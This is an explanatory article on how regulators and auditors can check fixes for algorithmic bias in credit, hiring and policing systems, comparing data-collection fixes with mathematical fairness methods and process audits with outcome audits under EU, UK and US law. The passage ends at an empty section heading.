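# Auditing fixes for algorithmic bias: checking the data, the method and the outcome

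## Bias fixes and the audits that check them

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system that makes or supports decisions about people treats some groups worse than others without good reason. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, employers use them to rank CVs, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The groups usually differ in a protected characteristic, a trait such as sex or race on which the law forbids discrimination. When a firm, a regulator or a newspaper finds bias in the firm's system, the firm normally responds with a bias fix, a change meant to make the system treat groups more equally.

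Firms have broadly two ways to fix a biased algorithm. They can gather better data for the system to learn from, or they can apply a mathematical method that adjusts how it learns or decides. An audit is an independent check on the result. Data fixes can be easier to audit because anyone can count records, while checking a mathematical fix requires the auditor to judge statistical choices. How far this holds depends on where the unfairness came from.

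### How a model learns from records

Most of these systems are built with supervised learning. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues (2024), in *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describe it as predicting an outcome, such as default on a loan, from past cases. Each past case is a record made up of features and a label. The features are what the lender knew at the time, such as income, occupation and credit history. The label is the recorded result that the model learns to predict. A learning algorithm uses these records to find a rule that predicts labels from features with few mistakes, and the lender then applies the rule to new people whose result isn't yet known.

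The rule normally produces a score before a decision. In *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, X stands for a person's features and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the applicant would repay. The ideal score is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that an applicant with features x would repay. The firm picks a threshold t, which the data alone cannot determine, and approves when r(x) > t. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the threshold that minimises mistakes is 1/2. A lender that loses more on a bad loan than it forgoes by rejecting a good customer will set it higher.

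In an invented example, 80% of a lender's applicants belong to group A and 20% to group B. These applicants are the lender's target population, the people on whom it will use the system. Its first training file holds 10,000 past applications, 9,500 from A and 500 from B. Each is labeled with a loan officer's decision, approval or refusal. Because the labels don't record repayment, the model learns to predict what a loan officer would have decided, not who will repay.

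### Three places where unfairness enters

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe two engineers who try the same fix. One has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects images of women until they make up half the set, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a hiring model that rates women as suitable less often than men. He collects many more records of women, but his model doesn't improve, because its labels were people's ratings of candidates and the new records carried the same sort of ratings as the old ones.

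The smile detector's problem was who was in the data. The lender's first file, with 95% A applicants and 5% B applicants, shows why this matters. Suppose a rule gets 90% of A applicants right and 50% of B applicants, no better than a coin toss. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%. Perfecting the rule for B would add only 2.5 points, so learning B's patterns does little to improve an algorithm that is judged on overall accuracy. Something similar happens in practice. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite work showing that a classifier trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising bridegrooms, for example, in pictures from Pakistan or India than in Western ones.

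The problem with the hiring model was in what its labels record. A label often stands in for what the firm cares about, as a rating does for ability, an arrest for a crime, or a loan officer's approval for creditworthiness. Random errors in the labels do limited damage because, as Suresh and Guttag point out, a model with enough data learns what it would have learned from correct labels. Label bias is error that is systematically worse for one group, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. If the lender's officers rejected B applicants whom they would have approved as members of A, a model trained on those decisions will tend to do the same.

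Labels can also be accurate and still reflect past injustice, which is called historical bias. For example, the officers may have held everyone to one standard, but B applicants had lower incomes because employers had long shut them out of better jobs. An auditor who has only the file cannot tell historical bias from label bias. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), whether historical bias is present at all depends on a prior assumption about the sense in which the groups are equal.

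The third source of bias is how the firm fits and uses the model. One model for everybody can fail a group for whom the same feature means something different. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, differ in complex ways across ethnicities and sexes, so a single model for predicting complications may suit no group best even if all are equally represented in the data. A model can also use a proxy, which is a variable that stands in for another, such as a postcode for race. A proxy can reproduce a racial pattern even when the data has no race column. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues recount how Amazon picked areas for same-day delivery by their concentration of Prime members. Majority-Black neighbourhoods had fewer members and so were less likely to get the service. People who act on the model's output can also introduce bias. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues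 cite a study of bail decisions in which human overrides of the algorithm widened the gap in release rates between Black and white defendants.

### Two kinds of fix

A data-collection fix, like the one used for the smile detector, changes which people or records the system learns from. The invented lender could find 1,500 more applications from group B and drop 1,500 from group A, leaving 8,000 from A and 2,000 from B. This matches the 80/20 split among applicants, but representativeness involves much more than group counts. It is how closely a dataset matches the target population in the respects that matter for the decision. Replacing the coin-toss rule for B with a perfectly accurate one would now add 10 points of overall accuracy instead of 2.5.

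| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Records in the first file | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Records in the repaired file | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Loan officers' approvals in the repaired file | 4,800 (60%) | 800 (40%) | 5,600 (56%) |

Suresh and Guttag treat dataset creation as a chain of functions: one samples people from the population, and another turns each person's true quality into a recorded label. Collecting more records changes only the first function, so if the officers who labelled the records were prejudiced, the lender now has four times as many examples of their prejudice.

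A mathematical fairness method uses a formula or algorithm to change a model's weights, training objective, search or decision thresholds. For example, the lender could keep the approval threshold for group A at a score of 0.5 and gradually lower the threshold for group B until it approves the same share of both groups. This adds no new people to the data. Other methods act earlier, by changing the weight of each record or the quantity that the learning algorithm minimises.

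The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), discusses nearly the same case, a bank's system that gives women lower credit scores, in its guidance *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* If the cause is too few women among past borrowers, the bank may be able to add records of women. If the cause is past prejudice, the ICO suggests modifying the data, the learning process or the finished model, but warns that these techniques may contradict non-discrimination law. The chapter that contains this advice, *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023), is under review after a change in the law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly addresses poor representation with stratified collection (sampling each group separately) and bias that arises during learning with a training objective that weights the groups.

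Reweighting falls between the two kinds. If the lender cannot find any more B applicants, it can give each A record in the first file a weight of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and each B record a weight of 0.20/0.05, which is 4. The 9,500 A records then count as 8,000 and the 500 B records as 2,000, the same proportions as in the repaired file. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues think this is likely to work where the problem is a shortage of minority records, provided that the people in the file resemble the rest of their group. Reweighting uses a formula, so it belongs with the mathematical methods, but an auditor could check the weights with simple arithmetic. It is harder to check whether the 500 people resemble the rest of group B, because weighting their records adds no information about anyone else.

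### Process audits and outcome audits

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that analyses DNA evidence, treats an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. A process audit of a decision-making system targets how the firm built it, including its data, records and methods. An outcome audit measures the system's decisions and how they differ between groups. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, similarly distinguishes broad audits of an organisation's development process from narrow audits that compare a system's outputs for different inputs, and argues that broad audits should include narrow ones.

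Some audits examine almost only an organisation's processes or almost only a tool's outcomes. The drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor in 2021 to assess its use of AI. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) reports that the audit relied on interviews with key decision-makers and a review of sample documents. It included no detailed review of source code, datasets or model outputs, which surprised some interviewees. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144 focuses on outcomes. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Under the rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, DCWP (2023), the auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people in each sex and race or ethnicity category, which doesn't require knowing how the vendor built the tool.

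*Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), sorts audits into governance, empirical and technical types. The DRCF brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators.

| DRCF category | What the auditor examines | The DRCF's example | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Policies, procedures and documentation | Conformity assessments in the draft EU AI Act | Process audit |
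| Empirical | Inputs and outputs | The news organisation ProPublica's comparison of predicted with actual reoffending | Outcome audit |
| Technical | Data, source code and method | Peer review of code at Google | Mostly process audit |

The fixes and audits don't always match up exactly. A technical audit can include running test data through the model, and if the auditor splits the results by group, that part measures outcomes. A governance audit can look at how often human reviewers simply accept the system's recommendations, which also requires data on decisions.

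The DRCF's technical category is the most relevant to bias fixes. It covers the check that training data is balanced, the review of the loss function (the formula that defines what counts as a mistake during training), and any technical controls for bias. A process audit that covers only governance, as AstraZeneca's did, therefore includes neither the supposedly easy data check nor the supposedly hard loss function review.

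### Counting approvals and errors

Outcome audits use a few simple rates. One is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. In the repaired file, the loan officers' selection rates were 60% for group A and 40% for group B. Auditors often divide one group's rate by the other's to get an impact ratio. A gap like this is a reason to look further, but it does not prove discrimination. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues stress that groups can differ in income or other things that a lender may have good reason to consider.

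The other two rates measure mistakes, so calculating them requires a standard for the right answer. In lending, approval is the positive decision and repayment is the good outcome. The false positive rate is the approval rate among applicants who would not repay, and the false negative rate is the refusal rate among those who would. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants from one group would repay, and a lender approves 56 of those 70 and 9 of the other 30. Its selection rate is 65%, its false negative rate is 14/70 = 20%, and its false positive rate is 9/30 = 30%.

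Whether a false positive or a false negative hurts the person depends on which prediction is called positive. In lending, where the positive prediction is that the applicant will repay, a false negative denies a loan to a creditworthy applicant. In ProPublica's investigation, the positive prediction was "high risk", so the error that hurt defendants was a false positive, meaning a high-risk rating for someone the police did not arrest again.

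The hypothetical lender cannot calculate either error rate against repayment, because the people it refused never had a loan to repay. Credit data generally has this gap. The lender can compare the model's decisions with its labels, but those labels are the loan officers' decisions. A model that copied the officers exactly would have false positive and false negative rates of zero in both groups, and it would still approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

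## Choosing whether to examine the process or the outcome

The claim under test is that a regulator can verify a data-collection fix by inspecting the data, but needs new expertise to verify a mathematical one. This claim is about process audits, which examine the fix itself. An outcome audit of the invented lender would compare how groups A and B fare under its new model, using the same arithmetic whichever fix the lender had chosen. An auditor therefore has to decide whether to inspect the fix at all before asking how hard that would be.

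### The case for measuring outcomes

*Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias* (Cowgill and Tucker, 2019) argues that governments should regulate the effects of algorithms on people rather than the algorithms' inputs. Cowgill and Tucker compare input rules, such as bans on sensitive variables and demands for transparency, to "command-and-control" environmental regulation, which tells firms what technology to install. A firm that has installed the required equipment has no reason to go further, and it may obey the wording of the rule without polluting any less. Economists usually prefer a carbon tax or an emission standard, which targets the pollution and lets each firm find the cheapest way to reduce it.

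Cowgill and Tucker also think that a model's inner workings are a poor guide to its effects. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped a CV-screening tool that marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Cowgill and Tucker object that Reuters didn't report how the tool scored any other college. The weight on a category often has meaning only relative to a baseline that the programmer picks. If college X is the baseline at 0, college Y might get −2 and college Z −5. With Z as the baseline, the same model gives X +5 and Y +3, and it ranks the candidates in the same order. Reuters also didn't compare the tool with Amazon's human recruiters, who might have marked women down more. These are good objections to the published evidence, though they don't show that the tool treated women fairly.

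Cowgill's own field experiment in hiring is stronger support. The algorithm in that study appeared to give negative weight to candidates from non-elite colleges, yet those candidates gained disproportionately when the firm used it, because human recruiters had penalised them even more. In another study, Tucker and a co-author found that online advertisements for science and technology jobs reached fewer women than men because other advertisers were bidding up the price of showing ads to women. An auditor reading the code would have found an instruction to minimise the advertiser's costs and nothing about gender.

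Cowgill and Tucker compare auditing outcomes to approving drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration relies on trials to decide whether a drug works, even though nobody knows the exact mechanism of many popular drugs. They would like firms to run similar experiments, screening some candidates with the new algorithm and others with the old process. The firm could then see whose result depends on the choice of method and how those people perform. An outsider could interpret the experiment without seeing any code. Such experiments are rare, however, and they raise ethical problems when the decision is about a job or a prison sentence.

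### The Becker test

An outcome audit needs a standard for what counts as bias. Economists often use the Becker test, named after Gary Becker, which compares the productivity of the marginal people accepted from each group, meaning the least qualified who got in. Productivity is whatever the decision-maker should be maximising, which for a lender is repayment. If the marginal borrower from group B is more likely to repay than the marginal borrower from group A, the lender has been holding group B to a higher standard.

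Averages can hide this. Suppose the lender accepts anyone from A with at least a 70% chance of repaying, but requires 80% from B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chance of repayment for approval | 70% | 80% |
| Share of borrowers at that minimum | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of repayment for all other borrowers | 95% | 90% |
| Average repayment | 90% | 85% |

The lender would refuse a B applicant with a 75% chance of repaying and approve an A applicant with a 70% chance. An auditor who looked only at the averages might still conclude that the lender is more lenient with B.

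Marginal candidates are hard to find when people make the decisions, because a recruiter usually records who was hired and not how everyone ranked. Researchers can find them when a lender assigns applications to its examiners at random. The marginal applicants are those who would get a loan from a lenient examiner but not from a strict one. Cowgill and Tucker cite a study that used this method and found bias against immigrants and older applicants. Marginal candidates are easier to find when an algorithm is used, because it gives everyone a score.

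Cowgill and Tucker acknowledge several limits of the test. It can't certify a model before deployment, because an employer has to hire people before anyone can measure how they perform. It also measures a model against an absolute standard, so a model could fail while still being less biased than the loan officers it replaced. Accurate profiling by race or sex could pass, even where the law forbids it. The test also depends on accurate measures of productivity. If a prejudiced supervisor rates the marginal hires, its results will reflect that prejudice.

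### Testing a model before it has customers

*The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) proposes an outcome test that a regulator can run earlier. Gillis, a law professor, argues that US fair lending law has mostly focused on the inputs to a decision, and that this no longer works when a machine learns from many variables. She uses "input fallacy" to mean the hope that excluding the right inputs will produce a non-discriminatory algorithm. Goldman Sachs relied on this kind of argument in 2019, when it responded to a complaint that a man had received a credit limit twenty times higher than his wife's by saying that its algorithms had no information about customers' gender.

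Gillis tested the idea with a simulated lender. She took real mortgage applications from the Boston area, added simulated defaults, and trained a model on 2,000 applicants with more than 40 variables each. She then applied it to another 2,000. The model did not use race, but it still tended to predict higher default risk for minority applicants. When she removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the gap between the groups' median predictions narrowed but did not disappear. Part of the narrowing happened because a model with fewer variables makes more similar predictions for everyone.

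She could also predict protected characteristics from the other variables. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, her predictions scored 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the area's median and 0.90 for marital status. The defaults were simulated, so her results show how exclusion can fail but do not measure the gap at any real lender. They still matter for the claim about data fixes, because an auditor could easily confirm that the race column and ten others were gone and learn very little about how the model treats minority applicants.

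Excluding race from a model can even widen a racial gap. In another of Gillis's simulations, colleges discriminate against minority applicants, so the lack of a degree is a weaker sign of ability for minority borrowers than for white borrowers. A model without race as an input has to treat a missing degree the same way for everyone, so it overstates the risk of minority borrowers. There is some evidence of a similar effect among human decision-makers. Cowgill and Tucker cite a field experiment in which employers discriminated more by race once the law stopped them from asking about criminal records.

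Gillis's alternative has three steps:

1. The lender chooses its inputs and algorithm and produces a finished pricing rule.
2. The regulator applies the rule to a dataset of hypothetical borrowers, which it can keep secret from the lender.
3. The regulator examines the resulting prices for discrimination.

This is possible before launch because an automated rule exists before any customer has a loan. *Big Data and Discrimination*, an earlier essay by Gillis and Jann Spiess, also treats automated pricing as more transparent, even though the pricing's complexity limits how far existing law can apply.

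The difficult part is the third step. Gillis suggests asking whether the rule treats "similarly situated" borrowers alike, and whether it widens or narrows disparities compared with a baseline such as the lender's old method. But the answer to the question about similar borrowers depends on who counts as similar. The invented lender's officers approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Suppose that 75% of A and 25% of B have high incomes, and that the officers approved 70% of high-income and 30% of low-income applicants in both groups. This produces exactly the same totals:

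- Group A: 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%
- Group B: 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%

An auditor who accepts income as a legitimate reason for the gap will find none of it unexplained, while one who thinks B's lower incomes reflect past exclusion from good jobs may count all 20 points as unexplained. Gillis leaves the criteria open because lawyers still disagree about what discrimination law is for. Her test moves the argument away from the inputs, but someone still has to decide which reasons for a gap are legitimate.

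### The case for inspecting the process

One argument for process audits is that they can be done before a model causes harm. Gillis's test weakens this argument, because a regulator can also see a model's prices or approvals before launch. But the regulator can't yet see whether the new borrowers will repay. To check for mistakes at that stage, it has to rely on old loans, which cover only people the lender approved.

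Process audits also work where nobody will ever observe the outcome, as with the applicants the lender refused. The Becker test avoids this problem because it needs data only on the marginal borrowers who got loans. Some outcome audits, such as those under New York City's hiring law, avoid it by counting only decisions. But in creative and white-collar jobs it may be unclear what the employer should be maximising, and then there is no outcome for the Becker test to compare. A process auditor can still check who is in the data and what the label records. It is harder to judge whether the label is the right one, because that also depends on what good performance is.

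The best argument for process audits is that an outcome gap does not reveal its own cause.

 

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, split a gap in predictions into three parts. Base rate differences are real differences in the outcome of interest. Measurement error differences arise when the recorded outcome departs from the real one by more for one group. Estimation error differences arise when the model predicts the recorded outcome less accurately for one group. Suppose the lender switches its label to repayment, but its records wrongly mark some B borrowers as having defaulted:

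| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True repayment | 78% | 70% | 8 points | 8 (base rates) |
| Recorded repayment | 78% | 62% | 16 points | 8 (measurement error) |
| Average prediction | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 4 (estimation error) |

An auditor who sees only the predictions will find a gap of 20 points. Adding records from group B might remove 4 of those points, and correcting the repayment records would remove another 8. The remaining 8 come from the borrowers' circumstances, which the lender can't change by adjusting its model. To divide the gap this way in a real audit, the auditor needs a measure of true repayment, which the lender's file may not include.

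Rambachan and colleagues describe an algorithm that affected the care of millions of US patients. Hospitals used it to direct the sickest patients to extra help, but it produced large racial disparities in enrolment because it predicted the cost of a patient's care instead of the patient's health. Adding more patients to the data would not have corrected that choice of label.

Inspecting the data can also mislead an auditor about the direction of the bias. For example, judges might release white defendants with up to a 30% risk of missing their court date, but Black defendants only up to 20%. The Black defendants they release would then tend to be lower risk than the white defendants they release. A model trained on who missed court among those released could learn this and favour Black defendants, reversing the judges' bias. The invented lender's first model, trained on its officers' decisions,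 would instead copy their prejudice. Prejudiced people produced the data in both cases, so to tell them apart, an auditor has to understand what the label records and how people came to be in the file.

Cowgill and Tucker accept that inspecting inputs is a useful diagnostic, since a firm can fail an outcome test without learning what to change. They object only to laws that regulate inputs.

### When the firm may want to discriminate

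So far, the firm's bias might have come from carelessness or bad luck. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) uses a mathematical model to study what a regulator should do if some firms want to discriminate. The regulator doesn't know which firms do, or which characteristics predict performance.

When people make the decisions, letting firms consider more characteristics helps honest firms predict better but gives discriminating firms more ways to screen out the disadvantaged group. The regulator's best available rules resemble existing law, with bans on using protected characteristics and tests for disproportionate harm, but some discrimination always remains under them.

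Algorithms change the result if firms must disclose the training data, the training procedure and the decision rule. The regulator can then see which characteristics are predictive and require every firm with the same prediction problem to select people in the same way. It no longer needs to ban inputs, so firms may use any characteristic that predicts the outcome, and discrimination in the model falls to zero.

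This conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that everyone agrees on which outcome to predict and that people with the same characteristics perform equally well on average, whichever group they belong to. The hospital algorithm would violate the first assumption, because a hospital may care about costs while society cares about health. The model also assumes that the regulator can understand a complete training procedure, but according to the claim being tested, regulators lack that expertise.

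Disclosure also has risks. Cowgill and Tucker warn that it can help competitors collude or copy an innovation, and help applicants game the system. These risks are greatest when a firm has to publish its algorithm, and confidential disclosure to a regulator would reduce them.

Their worry about evasion is harder to answer, and it applies to outcome audits as well. Firms can avoid scrutiny of their algorithms by going back to human judgment. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let 1.6 million women sue Wal-Mart as a class, because the company had left pay and promotion to its branch managers and so had no common policy to challenge. If it had used a single algorithm for those decisions, the women would have had a common policy to challenge. Tucker and a co-author also found that hospitals became a third less likely to adopt electronic records after states made those records easier to use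 in court. A regulator that audits only algorithms may push firms towards human decisions, which are harder to examine and possibly more biased.

### Conditions that favour each audit

| | Favours an outcome audit | Favours a process audit |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The regulator can test the model on sample cases, or can wait for results | Mistakes would do serious harm before anyone could measure them |
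| Results | The firm soon learns whether each decision was right | Many people's results never become known |
| Numbers | Each group receives many decisions | Decisions are too few to compare reliably |
| Purpose | To find out whether groups fare differently | To find out why, and which fix would help |
| Access | The auditor can see decisions or run the model, but can't see inside | The firm must disclose its data, training procedure and decision rule |
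| Main risk | The firm could follow a rule about methods without changing its results | The measured outcome may itself be biased |

The invented lender meets conditions for examining both the process and the outcome. Before launch, a regulator could run the lender's model on hypothetical applicants and compare approvals across groups. It would also need to check what the labels record. Once the first loans had matured, it could compare repayment by marginal borrowers across groups.

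## Obtaining the data, records and access an audit needs

A regulator needs a copy of the lender's model, or a way to query it, to run it on hypothetical applicants. It also needs the lender's files to find out what the labels record. An auditor does better to ask for specific items, because a firm that receives a vague request for evidence of fairness can choose what to send.

### What to request

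| Item | Most useful for | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection records | Data-collection fix | Where the 1,500 extra group B applications came from, and which A records the lender dropped | Whether the new people resemble other B applicants |
| Group counts before and after | Data-collection fix, reweighting | That B's share of the file rose from 5% to 20% | Whether the labels are fair |
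| Label definitions and instructions | Both kinds of fix | That the label is an officer's approval and not repayment | Whether the officers were prejudiced |
| Training code and settings | Mathematical method | Which weights, objective or thresholds the lender used | How much the decisions changed |
| The model before and after the fix | Both kinds of fix | How the fix changes decisions about the same applicants | Whether the new decisions are right |
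| Decision logs | Both kinds of fix | What happened to real applicants, including when staff overrode the model | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |

All of this assumes that the material is authentic, which takes separate checks.

The auditor needs both the old and new models even when the fix was to collect new data. Suppose the old model approved 40% of group B applicants in spring and the new one approves 48% in autumn. Some of that 8-point rise may have come from better-qualified people applying in autumn. If the auditor runs the old model on the autumn applicants from group B and it approves 46%, the fix accounts for only 2 points. A lender that collected new data and also lowered a threshold should supply a third version, with the new data and the old threshold. Without it, the auditor can't tell which change raised approvals.

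### When the vendor refuses

A firm or public body that bought its system may not have these items. South Wales Police used facial recognition cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and a civil liberties campaigner, Ed Bridges, took the force to court. A witness for the vendor, NEC, said that the training images included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but NEC kept the details confidential for commercial reasons. Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, said that without access to the data he could not tell whether the software discriminated.

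In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal found that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never tried to check, directly or through an independent expert, whether the software was biased. The court did not find that it was. The judges thought the secrecy of the vendor, NEC, was understandable, but held that the police could not pass their duty to a vendor.

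The force couldn't fill the gap with outcome data either. It knew who had triggered false matches, but for privacy reasons it almost immediately deleted the faces of everyone who triggered no match. So nobody knew how many women or Black people had walked past the cameras, which made it impossible to calculate a false match rate for each group. A buyer can avoid both problems by insisting, while the vendor still wants the sale, that the contract provide access to training data and require group totals to be kept.

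### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems ("providers") to do much of the work that these records would document. High-risk uses include credit scoring and recruitment. Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 10*, the official text as amended in July 2026, applies the article's quality criteria to the data used to train, validate and test a model. Paragraph 2 lists eight matters that a provider's data governance must cover, and an auditor could ask the invented lender about each.

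| Clause | Matter | Question for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Design choices | Why predict approval and not repayment? |
| 2(b) | How and where the provider collected the data, and for what original purpose | Who supplied the extra B applications? |
| 2(c) | Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | Which records did staff remove or correct? |
| 2(d) | Assumptions about what the data measure | Does an officer's approval measure creditworthiness? |
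| 2(e) | Availability, quantity and suitability of data | Were 500 B records enough? |
| 2(f) | Examination for possible biases | Did officers treat similar A and B applicants alike? |
| 2(g) | Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | What did the lender change, and what happened? |
| 2(h) | Data gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them | What does the lender know about people it refused? |

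The examination in 2(f) covers biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs shape its later inputs. This feedback occurs, for example, when a lender trains its next model on the loans its current model approved.

Paragraph 3 requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The Commission's non-binding summary omits the qualifications and describes the required data as simply representative and free of errors, so an auditor should work from the article itself. A provider can combine several datasets to meet the standard, so a file with few B applicants isn't automatically a breach.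 Under paragraph 4, the data must also account for the setting in which the system will be used, so a file of city borrowers may not suit a lender that serves farmers. For systems that involve no training, paragraph 6 applies these rules only to the test data.

Article 10 is much more detailed about data than about mathematical fairness methods, which it covers only as possible "measures" under 2(g). Under Article 74, national authorities enforcing the Act can likewise get a provider's documentation and datasets more easily than its source code, which they can demand only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Journalists and rejected applicants do not have these powers.

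The article also sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to supply more detail in a standard on managing bias (prEN 18283) and another on the quality and governance of datasets (prEN 18284). Both were still drafts when the Commission's original deadline passed in April 2025. Following a standard gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance only once the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal.

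None of these duties binds the lender yet. The final amendments to the EU AI Act moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The 2027 deadline covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy writing before the final vote, gave the date as 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned. The 2028 deadline covers AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

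### Using sensitive data to find bias

A firm that wants to test for racial bias usually has to process data on race. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, health and religion but not sex or age. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) analyses Article 10(5), the AI Act's original provision for resolving this conflict between privacy and non-discrimination law. The 2026 amendments replaced it with a broader Article 4a, which covers all AI systems and models, not just high-risk ones (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Lawmakers rejected a Commission proposal to relax the test for using such data from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

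The text of *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial site, sets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The firm limits reuse of the data and protects them, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the firm documents that access.
4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
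5. The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The firm records why it needed the sensitive data.

The fourth and fifth conditions protect applicants but make an outside audit harder. Read literally, the fourth stops a lender that relies on Article 4a from showing its race data to a private auditor, though the lender could still run the auditor's calculation itself and hand over the totals. Under the fifth, an auditor who arrives late may find nothing to recalculate, much as in the Bridges case, so an auditor should ask the firm to save group totals before it deletes the individual records. Article 4a also only permits this kind of testing. Its second paragraph, which covers deployers and systems that aren't high-risk, expressly creates no duty to look for bias.

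### Lending law in the United States

For decades, US lending rules gave lenders a strong reason to compare outcomes by group. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender could not justify it, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Lending regulations called this the "effects test".

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule on 22 April 2026 that removed the test from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, now states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. The CFPB expected the rule to lower lenders' costs but had no data to estimate by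 how much, and it acknowledged that some consumers might have weaker legal protection or more difficulty getting credit.

The CFPB had already changed its own inspections. The law firm Venable, in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), reports that the bureau told Congress in spring that it no longer used disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. This changes which records matter, because a gap in approval rates is weak evidence of intent, while emails, design notes and code that uses race could be strong evidence. The invented lender lowered its threshold for group B to reduce a disparity, but that might look like intentional discrimination against group A, so a lender in that position has a reason to be careful about what it documents.

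A second CFPB rule, issued on 1 May, reduced the data available to outsiders. Lenders to small businesses no longer have to report prices or reasons for denial under that programme, and the rule removed detailed race and ethnicity categories.

In May, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organisations sued over the April rule. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it remains in force. Both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts appeals, possibly up to the Supreme Court, and says the conservative majority there may agree with the CFPB.

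Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also covers home financing, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this Act allows disparate-impact claims. In January 2026 the housing department proposed removing its own disparate-impact regulations. *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, later described the proposal as still pending. Even if the department finalises it, the court's ruling will stand.

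States can also act. Illinois and New Jersey have moved to preserve or strengthen disparate-impact liability in lending, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled, according to the *September White Paper* (2026) from the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group. Fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued on 17 September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending, according to NFHA (2026). A US auditor therefore has to identify the type of loan and the state before working out which records a lender can be made to produce.

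### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new act on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new act drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to another law firm's summary, ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

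Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a developer that sells a system for decisions about credit, jobs, housing and similar matters to describe to its customers the system's known limitations and the categories of data used in training, as far as it knows them. The developer must keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years. For three years after each decision, a business that uses such a system must keep the records needed to show compliance. These may include documentation of "material mitigation changes", which could cover a bias fix.

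This would give an auditor limited help. A list of data categories contains no group counts, and the act protects trade secrets. A lender that builds a model solely for its own use also appears to fall outside the definition of a developer, so that provision would not require it to describe its training data to anyone. But the act makes it more likely that the attorney general could establish which version of a model produced a decision.

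### How limited access distorts the results

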